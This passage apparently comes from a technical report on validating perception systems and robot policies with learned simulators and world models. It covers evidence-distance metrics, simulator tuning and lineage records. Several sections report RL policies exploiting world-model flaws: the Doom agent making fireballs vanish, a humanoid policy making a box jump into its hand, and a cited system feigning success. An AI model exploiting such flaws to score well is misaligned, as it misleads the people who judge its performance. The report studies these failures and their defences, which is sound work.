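Paired trials reveal hidden failures directly, but testers need simulators mostly for situations where they have no real images. They check the simulator on the pairs they have, and if the system gives the same output for both images in each pair, they tend to trust the simulator in new situations.

This trust is misplaced if the system relied on different features in the two images. For example, a detector might recognise uncovered tanks by their gun barrels in photographs, but by an unnaturally crisp outline in generated pictures. Its outputs match on every uncovered tank. A net hides the real barrel, but the generator still draws the crisp outline, so the detector misses the real tank and finds the simulated one. Testers could not have predicted this from the matching outputs, but they might have by comparing the features the detector relied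 on in each image.

Companies usually compare outputs. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waabi recreates real drives in a simulator, lets the same software drive both versions, and compares the two paths. The realism score is 100 × (1 − average relative distance between the paths). Waabi's simulator scored 99.7%, a figure the company still cited in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (Axios, 2026). Urtasun, Waabi's founder, prefers matched drives to overall statistics because a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. For example, the software might brake for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator but for scraps of tyre that it mistakes for obstacles on the road. The two paths in a matched drive can also agree for the wrong reasons, since the score measures only where the vehicle went.

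### Finding what the system relied on

Researchers can find out what a network relied on by looking for the smallest change to an image that shifts the network's output. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) does this for real and simulated road images and compares where the changes fall.

Let $s(x)$ be a single number that summarises the output for image $x$, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel shows drivable road. The method sets a target $s^*$ that differs from $s(x)$ by 0.1, then adjusts the pixels step by step to find an altered image $x'$ that minimises

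$$\big(s(x') - s^*\big)^2 + w\,\mathrm{mean}|x' - x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

The first term is small when the output is near its target, and the second is small when the image has changed little. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. The method keeps the least-changed image produced along the way that moved the output by at least 0.08.

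The size of the change at each pixel forms a map, $M$, which the researchers average over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. If the system reads the road edge to steer, the map should be brightest there. The evidence distance between a real image and its simulated counterpart is the mean squared difference between their maps:

$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_p(x_{\text{real}}) - M_p(x_{\text{sim}})\big)^2$$

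Suppose only one cell of the real map is above zero, at 0.03. If the simulated map has its 0.03 in a different cell, $D$ is about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. If it has 0.06 in the same cell, $D$ is about $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The distance therefore combines changes in the location and strength of the evidence. Safaei and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with maps scaled to the same total, and the results hardly changed.

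A map takes about a second to compute. But the search requires information about how each pixel affects the output, so a test agency would need access to the contractor's network, not just its outputs.

### Testing the measure with a planted cue

A measure of hidden reliance is hard to check because nobody knows what an ordinary network relies on. Safaei and colleagues therefore built a network that relied on evidence they knew. They added a small patch to the top left of road images and trained a copy of a steering network on images where the patch's brightness gave the correct steering angle and the road gave no information about it. They trained a second copy on images where the patch was uninformative, so it had to keep using the road.

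On 60 new images, the patch was set to match the original network's own steering output. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so comparing outputs could not tell them apart, but their maps differed. The copy that read the patch had 3.5 times as much of its map on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that read the road. The patch-reading copy's evidence distance from the original was also about twice as large as the road-reading copy's ($4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ against $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$).

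This is good evidence that the measure can detect a wrong reason, at least for steering. The patch was in an easy place, away from the road, and a similar experiment did not work for the networks that mark road and lane lines. The experiment also changed the system under test and kept the images the same, whereas a faulty simulator changes the images and leaves the system the same. An early attempt to plant a misleading cue in the simulated images produced no significant response. Safaei and colleagues attribute this to the simplified search they used to plant the cue, but the case that matters most for simulators remains untested.

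### Output agreement and evidence in 96 pairs

The main experiment used 96 photographs from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and the matching frames from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives with computer graphics. Ten versions of a diffusion model each generated a picture of every scene from a Virtual KITTI layout. Three frozen systems then processed the photographs and the generated pictures. One predicts a steering value, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines. This gave 2,880 cases (96 scenes × 10 model versions × 3 systems).

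In 426 of these cases (14.8%), the picture ranked high for appearance and output agreement even though the evidence had shifted a lot by the experiment's standards. This count depends on how the ranking rule defines "high" and "a lot", so 14.8% is not a failure rate. If appearance and output agreement were unrelated to the evidence, 13.5% of cases would meet the same criteria. The share would be lower than 13.5% if they reliably indicated whether the evidence had shifted, but it was slightly higher.

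Rank correlations tell a similar story. If agreement on outputs went together with agreement on evidence, then output agreement and evidence distance would have a strongly negative correlation. Safaei and colleagues found weak correlations in the main experiment and even weaker ones on 60 pairs from two drives left out of the generators' training:

| System | 96 main pairs | 60 held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
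| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Realism did not predict evidence distance much better. The correlation between evidence distance and a realism score that compares images through a pretrained encoder stayed between -0.22 and 0.22.

Noise alone could produce correlations near zero, though. The researchers recomputed evidence distance on the held-out pairs with a second method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The two versions had a correlation of only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines, so the measure may be too unreliable for those two systems to correlate with anything. The two methods agreed well for drivable area (0.87), so its weak correlations are the most convincing in the table.

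The generators were also poor. The drivable areas marked in the photograph and in the untuned generator's picture overlapped by only 38% on average (the area common to both divided by the area covered by either). "High" agreement was often high only relative to such scores. The experiment shows that evidence can shift with little change in the usual scores, but it cannot establish how often this happens in a simulator good enough for official tests.

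### Tuning a simulator until the system agrees

Nine of the ten generators had received feedback from one of the three systems during training. Some learned to make the system's outputs match those on real photographs, others to make its evidence match. The three that received feedback from the steering network went wrong:

| Feedback during training | Similarity to target image | Steering agreement | Drivable-area agreement |
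|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Steering outputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Steering evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Steering evidence by object type | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The similarity column compares each generated picture with the Virtual KITTI frame it was meant to reproduce, while the agreement columns compare outputs with those on the real photograph. In a separate check, all 36 pictures from these three generators failed a basic quality threshold, and Safaei and colleagues regard the generators as failures. Yet the one trained on steering evidence raised drivable-area agreement from 0.38 to 0.58, while a generator trained to match drivable-area outputs reached only 0.44. A tester who chose a simulator by drivable-area agreement would have picked the generator trained on steering evidence, even though its pictures failed the quality check.

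Safaei and colleagues do not explain the rise. Perhaps the drivable-area network marks a standard road shape whenever a picture is hard to read, and this shape overlaps well with most real roads. The evidence distance for drivable area gave no clear warning either, since it rose only from $1.50 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.58 \times 10^{-4}$, a small change compared with the variation between pairs. The steering network's evidence distance rose more, by about 40%, but its output agreement, which the tuning was meant to improve, also fell.

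Successful tuning may be more dangerous. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) proposed adjusting a simulator until a detector makes the same safety-relevant mistakes on real and synthetic images. They varied the contrast, brightness and sharpness of synthetic versions of 90 KITTI photographs and counted the nearby objects that the detector found in only one image of each pair. The aim is sound, because a simulator that reproduced every mistake would not hide any. But the count gives the same weight to hidden failures, where the detector finds an object only in the synthetic image, and false alarms, where it finds the object only in the real one.

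Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 real vehicles. In one simulator, it misses three of the same five vehicles, but also six that it finds in reality, for a total of eight mismatches. In another, every vehicle is easy to find, so the only mismatches are the five real misses. Tuning for the fewest mismatches would select the second simulator, which hides every failure. When a system passes most of the real scenes used for tuning, making the simulation easier is often the simplest way to increase agreement.

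The best settings also depend on the detector. For CARLA-style images, one of Cheng and colleagues' detectors had its fewest mismatches (105) with contrast at 0.8, brightness at 0.9 and sharpness at 1.0. Another had its most mismatches (123) at nearly the same settings, with sharpness at 1.1. So a tuned simulator, like a perception error model, may need refitting after the developers retrain the system. Cheng and colleagues chose and scored the settings on the same 90 images, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that real data used to calibrate a simulator cannot also serve as an independent check.

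Matching the evidence as well as the outputs might be safer. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on a single pair of images. Tuning a generator on drivable-area outputs alone reduced the output error by 74% but increased the evidence distance by 16%. Including evidence in the tuning reduced the output error just as much and increased the evidence distance by only 7%. On a larger held-out set, tuning that included evidence reduced the evidence distance for all three systems.

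The 2026 study did not reproduce that benefit. None of its nine tuned generators had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the untuned one. The cause of the difference is unclear, because the earlier work adjusted a generator's settings, while the 2026 study retrained the generator's weights and used a stricter set of pairs. With only 96 pairs, the 2026 study could also have missed a small benefit.

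Developers can instead adapt the detector to the simulator. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) fine-tunes detectors on altered images so that they respond more similarly to real and rendered scenes. This can raise agreement without correcting any of the simulator's flaws, and a detector trained to tolerate those flaws is no longer independent of the simulator.

### Grouping the evidence by object type

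An evidence distance tells an engineer that something has shifted but not what to repair. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore use a segmentation network, which labels each part of an image as road, building, sky or one of 16 other types. For each type $k$, they average the map over the $A_k$ grid cells with that label:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{A_k}\sum_{p\,:\,\text{label}(p)=k} M_p$$

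Comparing $c_k$ between the real and simulated images shows which types of object gained or lost influence. In the 96 pairs, poles, traffic lights, terrain and vegetation had less influence in the simulated images than in the real ones. The simulator's developers could start with these types, though small objects cover so few of the 256 cells that their figures are noisy.

The segmentation network is also a learned component, and it may share a backbone or training data with the simulator or the system under test. Its lineage therefore matters as much as theirs. If it labels a camouflaged tank as vegetation in both images, a shift of evidence from the gun barrel to the netting would stay within one type and barely show. *C-DFF* includes a partial check using Virtual KITTI's exact labels. Replacing the network's labels with these on the simulated side changed the average distance for lane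 lines from $2.28 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.52 \times 10^{-5}$. The difference is modest, but the network was labelling the kind of ordinary street scenes it had learned from, so the result may not hold for less familiar scenes.

### How far to trust the maps

Methods for explaining a network's output often disagree. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they met such disagreements in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, but notes that many of these methods calculate different things and should not be expected to agree. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output and compare the image with the same baseline. The low agreement between the two steering maps therefore does not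 prove that either is wrong, but it does mean that a tester could reach a different verdict on a simulator by choosing a different method.

The search can also miss its target. In 50 runs for the steering network in *C-DFF*, the target was only 0.1 from the starting output, but the final output was typically 0.40 from the target. The maps then showed a much larger change than intended. The later study's rule of keeping the smallest sufficient change should reduce this problem, although it still accepts changes that overshoot.

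A map may partly reflect the image rather than the network. When Safaei and colleagues replaced all the steering network's weights with random ones, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals. Two maps should therefore be somewhat similar whenever their images have the same layout. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) replayed one robot movement in reality and in simulation and compared the attention maps, which show how much weight a policy gives to each part of the image. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1. This is hard to interpret because the shared layout probably accounts for some of the similarity, and the paper gives no figure for a simulation known to be misleading.

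*Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) treats similar heatmaps from general-purpose encoders such as CLIP as a sign that a simulator is realistic. But these heatmaps show what the encoder responds to, and a drone's detector may respond to something else.

Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large evidence distance as a reason to inspect a scene or reject a simulated result, but a small distance does not establish that the simulator is safe to rely on. They tested the measure only on single daytime road images, with no moving vehicle responding to the system's decisions, so even using a large distance as a warning needs new tests before anyone applies it to aerial or infrared images.

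### The same wrong evidence in both

A small evidence distance can also mean that the system relies on the same misleading cue in reality and in simulation. Radar images of military vehicles are a likely example. The standard collection, MSTAR, contains ten types of vehicle, and networks identify about 99% of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the center of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. The network still named the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

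A network can identify a vehicle by the ground around it because the test images show the same terrain as the training images. Shaya tested this on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images of those scenes but 22.8% on three new scenes. A network that was given only the vehicles scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had caused some of the first network's errors.

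A generator trained on MSTAR would probably learn to draw each vehicle with its usual ground. A classifier that relies on the ground would then give the same outputs on real and generated images, for the same reason, so both the output check and the evidence check would pass. The classifier could still fail at a new site. Pretraining on radar images does not solve the problem. With the vehicles in MSTAR blacked out, SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

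Blacking out part of an image can mislead. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on flood detection by radar, notes that black can be a poor stand-in for "nothing there" in some fields. In a radar image, smooth water also looks dark. Shaya reduced this risk by training the networks on blacked-out images, so that the black square was not a new kind of input. Shaya also checked, on the newer collection, that the square's position alone revealed little about the vehicle type.

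A tester could apply the same check to a simulator by blacking out the vehicles in generated images and training a classifier on what remains. If the classifier can still tell the vehicle types apart, the generator has copied the link between vehicle and background. The test should then include each vehicle on ground where it did not appear in training.

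## Policies trained or judged inside learned world models

A detector gives one answer per image, so testers can check it one image at a time. A policy acts many times in a row, and in a world model nearly every frame it reacts to is the model's prediction. A mistake early in a run changes all the later frames and the actions the policy chooses in response.

### Failed actions that the model completes

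Suppose a robot's gripper closes two centimetres to the side of a cup. In reality the cup stays on the table, but a world model may well predict that it rises with the gripper.

The likely cause is the training data, since most robot recordings show a person successfully steering a robot through a task. If 980 of 1,000 recorded grasps succeed, a model that predicts that the cup will rise whenever the gripper closes near it is right 98% of the time. To do better, it would have to learn from the other 20 grasps how far off the gripper can be before it misses, and training rewards that improvement only slightly.

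Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeV2W*, tested three policies on four tasks, such as putting a bottle on a plate, both on a real arm and in their world model. The success rates had a correlation of 0.84, but were sometimes higher in the world model than on the real arm. They attribute this to training the world model mainly on successful demonstrations. When an action is slightly wrong, the model tends to show it succeeding.

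A policy that learned from the same demonstrations as the world model is weak in the same situations. The demonstrations include only the positions that a skilled operator gets into, so once the policy drifts a little to one side, it has no examples of how to recover and its errors grow. The world model's training data also includes few such positions, and the outcomes in it are nearly always good. Both $m(x)$ and $h(x)$ are therefore low near the demonstrations and high just outside them, so their covariance is positive even if the two networks share no weights. For example, a drone that learned to land on a ship from recordings of good landings could drift towards the edge of the deck, and a world model trained on those recordings may still predict a safe landing.

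### Counting the false successes

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked predicted outcomes case by case. Four policies made 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks in a physics simulator, which stood in for reality, and 96 of the attempts succeeded. Two world models each generated a video of every attempt from its first images and recorded actions. People then judged whether the task succeeded in each video, without knowing which model had made it.

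| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Hiding rate | 18% | 8% |
| Overall success rate (true rate 40.0%) | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

The average error in the last row covers 24 groups of ten attempts, one group for each combination of policy, task and visual setting. DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right, but only because its 11 false alarms nearly cancel its 12 hidden failures. The policies chose all their actions beforehand in the physics simulator and never reacted to a generated frame, so errors had less opportunity to build up than in a normal simulated test.

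DreamTrue's distinctive feature is counterfactual training on actions that nobody recorded. The developers take a recorded movement, shift the gripper's endpoint, and have the world model generate a video of the altered movement. No real video exists for comparison, so they use a second network, trained on tens of thousands of videos in which people had marked defects. It checks the generated video for impossible events, such as a cup rising after a missed grasp, and the world model then learns to avoid them.

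The fall from 12.9 to 7.1 points does not measure the effect of this training, because Ctrl-World is a different model and DreamTrue had also learned from recordings of that physics simulator. It is better to compare DreamTrue before and after the training. On 160 altered movements, three annotators found implausible interactions in 48.1% of the videos before it and 6.2% after. The improvement did not show up in a standard score that combines 15 measures of video quality, which went from 72.84 to 72.51 on ordinary recorded movements.

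The training penalises impossible events, but not plausible events that differ from what would really have happened. If the real gripper would have caught the cup, a video in which the cup stays on the table is wrong but looks natural. Li and colleagues also warn that when something blocks the camera's view, their method may reward an interaction that looks plausible but is physically incorrect.

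### Success rates in a closed loop

In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let policies react to the generated frames. Four policies opened and closed drawers in five world models, with 18 runs for each policy and task and up to 113 steps per run. The researchers compared the results with published success rates for the same policies on a real robot. They measured how closely each model's video matched recorded video using LPIPS, a perceptual distance where lower means a closer match.

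| World model | Video error (LPIPS) | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| InertialWorld | 0.147 | 15.1 points |
| WorldGym | 0.205 | 20.6 points |
| Vid2World | 0.244 | 29.0 points |
| RLVR-World | 0.168 | 31.7 points |
| DriftWorld | 0.266 | 42.1 points |

These are absolute differences, so they do not show whether the models were too easy or too hard. With only 18 runs per policy and task, chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 9 points. That might explain much of InertialWorld's error but not DriftWorld's.

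RLVR-World had the second-best video score but the second-worst success rates. Its video score is probably inflated, since 1,015 of the 1,024 recordings in the video test were in its training data. Even a score from recordings outside the training data might not reflect an error in the few pixels where the gripper touches the handle.

### Why the ranking can be right when the rates are wrong

Like a generated language test, a world model that inflates scores may still put policies in the right order. Let $s$ be a policy's real success rate, $h$ the share of its failures that the model hides, and $a$ the share of its successes that the model shows as failures. Its simulated success rate is

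$$s(1-a) + (1-s)h = h + (1-a-h)\,s$$

If $h$ and $a$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the score rises linearly with the real success rate. With $h = 0.4$ and $a = 0$, policies with real success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% score 52%, 70% and 88%. These scores rank the policies correctly and correlate perfectly with the real rates, but the worst policy appears to succeed more than half the time.

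The world model can rank policies incorrectly if $h$ differs between them. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and its failures are obvious, so the model shows only 10% of them as successes. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time, but its failures are near misses, and the model shows 60% of them as successes. A then scores 64% and B scores 80%. Policies that carefully imitate successful demonstrations are likely to produce near misses when they fail, so this problem may get worse as policies improve.

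In InertialWorld, the four policies had success rates of 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4%, and Gao and colleagues report that this ranking is correct. But each rate comes from 36 runs, so the middle two policies differ by a single run. The experiment shows that the model can separate a very weak policy from a good one, which is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

### Training inside the model

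The policies described so far were finished before anyone ran them in a world model. Developers also train policies inside world models by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward.

Training makes rare simulator errors much more important. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each succeed half the time in reality, but ten of them benefit from a flaw in the world model and score 95% there. A policy picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of those ten, while the highest scorer almost certainly is. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way among a very large number of small changes, so a policy trained in the simulator learns to reach situations where $h(x)$ is high.

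*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking of two policies. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the real rule that gives the probability of each next state, and $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ the world model's version of it. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect,

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

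$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi)$$

A drone can illustrate an example from the paper's proofs. The drone earns one point for each second in the air and nothing after a crash. Flying above the trees is safe, while flying below them carries a 1% risk of a crash every second. The world model swaps the two risks, so it predicts that flying below the trees is safe. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a drone that never crashes has a value of 100 points, and one with the 1% risk has a value of $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50. A policy trained in the model will fly below the trees, where the model predicts a value of 100 points but the true value is about 50. The model's predictions for any single second are still off by no more than one percentage point.

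### When reversals are unavoidable

The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy along with all slight variations of it. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the order of their real values or gives them all the same value. The proof considers how small changes to a policy raise or lower its value in reality and in the model. If a change raises the value in one and lowers it in the other, the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. If every change has the same direction of effect in both, the rankings are identical.

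Restricting training to good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is close to the best possible. However, the theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable and fully visible to the policy. Real vehicles move continuously and sense only part of their surroundings, and the paper leaves those cases to later work. The theorem also does not apply to a short list of finished policies, and the paper gives an example of three policies that every possible model ranks correctly. Choosing between three finished policies in a world model is therefore safer than training a new one there.

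A reversal may also be too small to matter. The paper therefore asks when a model can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ points in both directions, so that reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in any one-step prediction, measured as the greatest difference in the probability of any event. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, such reversals cannot occur as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that count, is no greater than

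$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of one point, this safe horizon is:

| Largest one-step error | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps |
| 0.1% | 33 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps |

Cutting the model's one-step error a hundredfold extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. The drone example has a one-step error of 1% and a horizon of about 100 steps, but only 11 steps would be safe. A policy that makes ten decisions a second and plans a hundred seconds ahead would need a model whose largest one-step error is about one in a million.

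The horizon is a worst-case guarantee, and many models with the same error will do better. But it is hard to use because $\delta$ is the largest error over all situations, including those missing from the data. A video model would also do badly on this measure because of harmless errors. If it places a cloud slightly too far left, the predicted and real frames are different states, which can count as a complete error.

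### The Doom agent

The best-known case of exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained an agent for a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play, then used them to train an encoder that compresses each frame into 64 numbers and a network that predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The agent then learned entirely inside this model.

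In some runs, the agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Movement cannot have either effect in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called temperature. They trained a separate agent at each temperature and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
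|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived for 210 steps in the game, so the agent trained at the lowest temperature was no better than random there, despite being nearly perfect in the model. At higher temperatures, the trick with the fireballs worked less reliably, so the agent had to learn to dodge. A developer who chose the temperature by the score inside the model would have picked the agent that was worst of the five in the game.

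The agent and the simulator were also unusually closely linked. Both received the game through the same encoder, and the agent also received the prediction network's internal state along with the current frame. This state gave the agent information about the simulator's workings that no player of the real game has.

Policies find loopholes in ordinary software too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that reached surprising solutions, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. In a game with fixed rules, a programmer can often find the faulty rule and rewrite it, but the fireball trick depended on the weights of a network, so there was no such rule to rewrite.

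### The box that jumped into the hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of the robot moving about and handling things without a fixed goal, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter world model on the recordings. Another network estimated from each predicted image whether the robot was doing the task, and the policy learned from these estimates, without demonstrations.

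The policy learned at least two tricks. In one, it moved the hand into the lifting pose, and the box jumped into the hand. In the other, it kept the hand well away from the box and drew the box closer with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force". The first trick resembles the false successes described earlier. The recordings presumably contained many images of a raised hand holding a box and few of a raised hand with the box still on the table.

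To repair the model, the researchers ran the exploiting policy on the real robot. The box stayed where it was, so the recordings captured what really happens after those movements. They retrained the model on the old and new recordings together, trained a policy in it again, and looked for new exploits. This took seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra recordings. In their example videos, the repaired model shows the box staying on the table. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that copied demonstrations.

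Amigo and colleagues also searched for errors by hand. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot inside the world model and looked for places where the model behaved strangely, and the team then recorded more data there. This can catch obvious faults before training starts, but it can miss faults that the policy would exploit to raise its score, because a person might not think to try the same actions.

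### Why a retest in the same model passes

Testing a finished policy from new starting positions in the same world model can show that it memorised particular situations, but not that it relies on a false rule, because the rule holds in the new situations too. The fireballs disappear in every game that the Doom model generates, and the box jumps into the hand wherever it stands on the table. In both cases the failure has a hiding rate of nearly 100% in that model, because the policy learned to depend on the same error that hides the failure.

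A second world model is a better test only if it lacks the same loophole. Two models may share a pretrained video generator, as Cosmos Policy and World-VLA-Loop do. If both also learned from recordings in which raised hands usually hold boxes, the box may jump in both models. A few real attempts would expose the trick, and a larger number could also correct the simulated success rate statistically.

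### Defences during training

The usual defence is to keep the policy away from situations where the model is unreliable. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe methods that penalise a policy for visiting uncertain states. In a simple version, the policy receives

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is the model's estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers can estimate $u$ by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The penalty has a cost, because the policy also avoids unfamiliar actions that would have worked.

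A more serious weakness is that models can be wrong without being uncertain. Amigo and colleagues drew eight predictions for each of 64 recorded robot movements and compared the spread of the predictions with their error. A ratio of spread to error near 1 would make the spread a good guide to the error. The ratio was 0.67 for their large world model and 0.28 for a smaller one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". Policies trained only in the smaller model failed in all 30 real attempts across three tasks. Disagreement between separately trained models has the same weakness if they all learned from the same recordings. They may all wrongly predict that the box rises, in which case the penalty for disagreement is zero.

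Another defence is to keep the imagined runs short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) starts each run from a recorded real situation and stops after a few steps, so errors have little time to accumulate. This fits the safe horizon, which shrinks as the model's errors grow. But short runs do not help much against an error that happens all at once. When the box jumps, the one-step error is close to 100%, and the formula with a tolerance of one point then gives a safe horizon of only two steps.

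Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead train a network to recognise unreliable video. They generate short clips for recorded actions, compare them with the real recordings and give each clip a hallucination score $H$ from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict this score without seeing the real recording. During training, the policy's reward $R$ becomes

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

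They set $\alpha$ to 0.3 in their main tests, so even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward.

Chen and colleagues trained the policies in a world model, then tested them in the ordinary robot simulator that the model imitated. Training with hallucination scores raised the success rate from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the success rate on the third group to 66.2%, but they chose that value after trying several on the same tasks. On a real robot, the policy trained with the scores succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and a policy from an earlier method in 29, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the first policy is better.

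In a check against human judgement, the score separated hallucinated clips from faithful ones well. Image quality alone did worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better. But the scoring network processes the clips through a frozen DINOv3 encoder, and the scores it was trained on were also partly based on DINOv3 similarity. If the world model was built on DINOv3 too, it could make errors that the scoring network fails to detect. Training would then steer the policy towards those undetected hallucinations, much as generators learned to score well on one encoder while getting worse on another.

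### Repairing the model

The defences above leave the world model's errors in place. Running an exploiting policy in reality, as Amigo and colleagues did, corrects them and also finds the ones that matter most to that policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose a repair that needs no new recordings. A person looks at two imagined runs and says which is more realistic, and the model learns to give the chosen run a higher probability. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the sequence of states in run $\sigma$, given its actions, then the model's predicted chance that the person chooses $\sigma_0$ over $\sigma_1$ is

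$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}$$

People comparing runs have to be asked about realism, because if they were asked which run did the task better, they might choose one in which the robot reaches a maze's exit by walking through a wall.

The method works in small puzzles, where a program that knows the true rules takes the place of the person. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, Bhamidipaty and colleagues raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2% by concentrating 1,600 comparisons where several models disagreed. Spreading the same number evenly gave 93.2%. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. Concentrating on disagreement gives little attention to errors that all the models share. People would also be of limited help with errors they cannot see, such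 as a radar return that is slightly too strong.

Real recordings are therefore the more promising repair for military systems, but they are expensive, and developers still need fresh trials afterwards to test the policy. For a humanoid robot, each round of repair takes less than an hour or so of recording, and the main risk is a dropped box. For an aircraft, each round means flying a policy that has learned to rely on something false, though a crewed aircraft, such as the F-16s in DARPA's programme, has a pilot who can take over.

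## Checking ancestry and measuring coincident errors

Testers can trace the ancestry of a simulator and the system under test to find what they share, and measure how often their errors coincide. They need to do both, because related models may fail on different inputs, and unrelated models may still fail on the same inputs.

### What a lineage record has to list

A list of the parts in the finished models would miss several kinds of sharing, such as a common labelling tool. A lineage record therefore needs the same five entries for each side:

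| Entry | Examples in the system under test | Examples in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Backbone, text encoder | Video generator, image compressor, text encoder |
| Datasets | Pretraining pictures, photographs used for fine-tuning | Pretraining pictures, flight or drive recordings |
| Labelling tools | Detector that drew the boxes | Model that wrote the captions |
| Networks used in the loss | Larger model that it learned to imitate | Encoder for a perceptual or alignment loss |
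| Judges | Model that filtered the training pictures | Encoder for the realism score, network that decides whether a run succeeded |

The record should also state whether anyone adjusted the simulator while looking at the system's results, which is another source of dependence.

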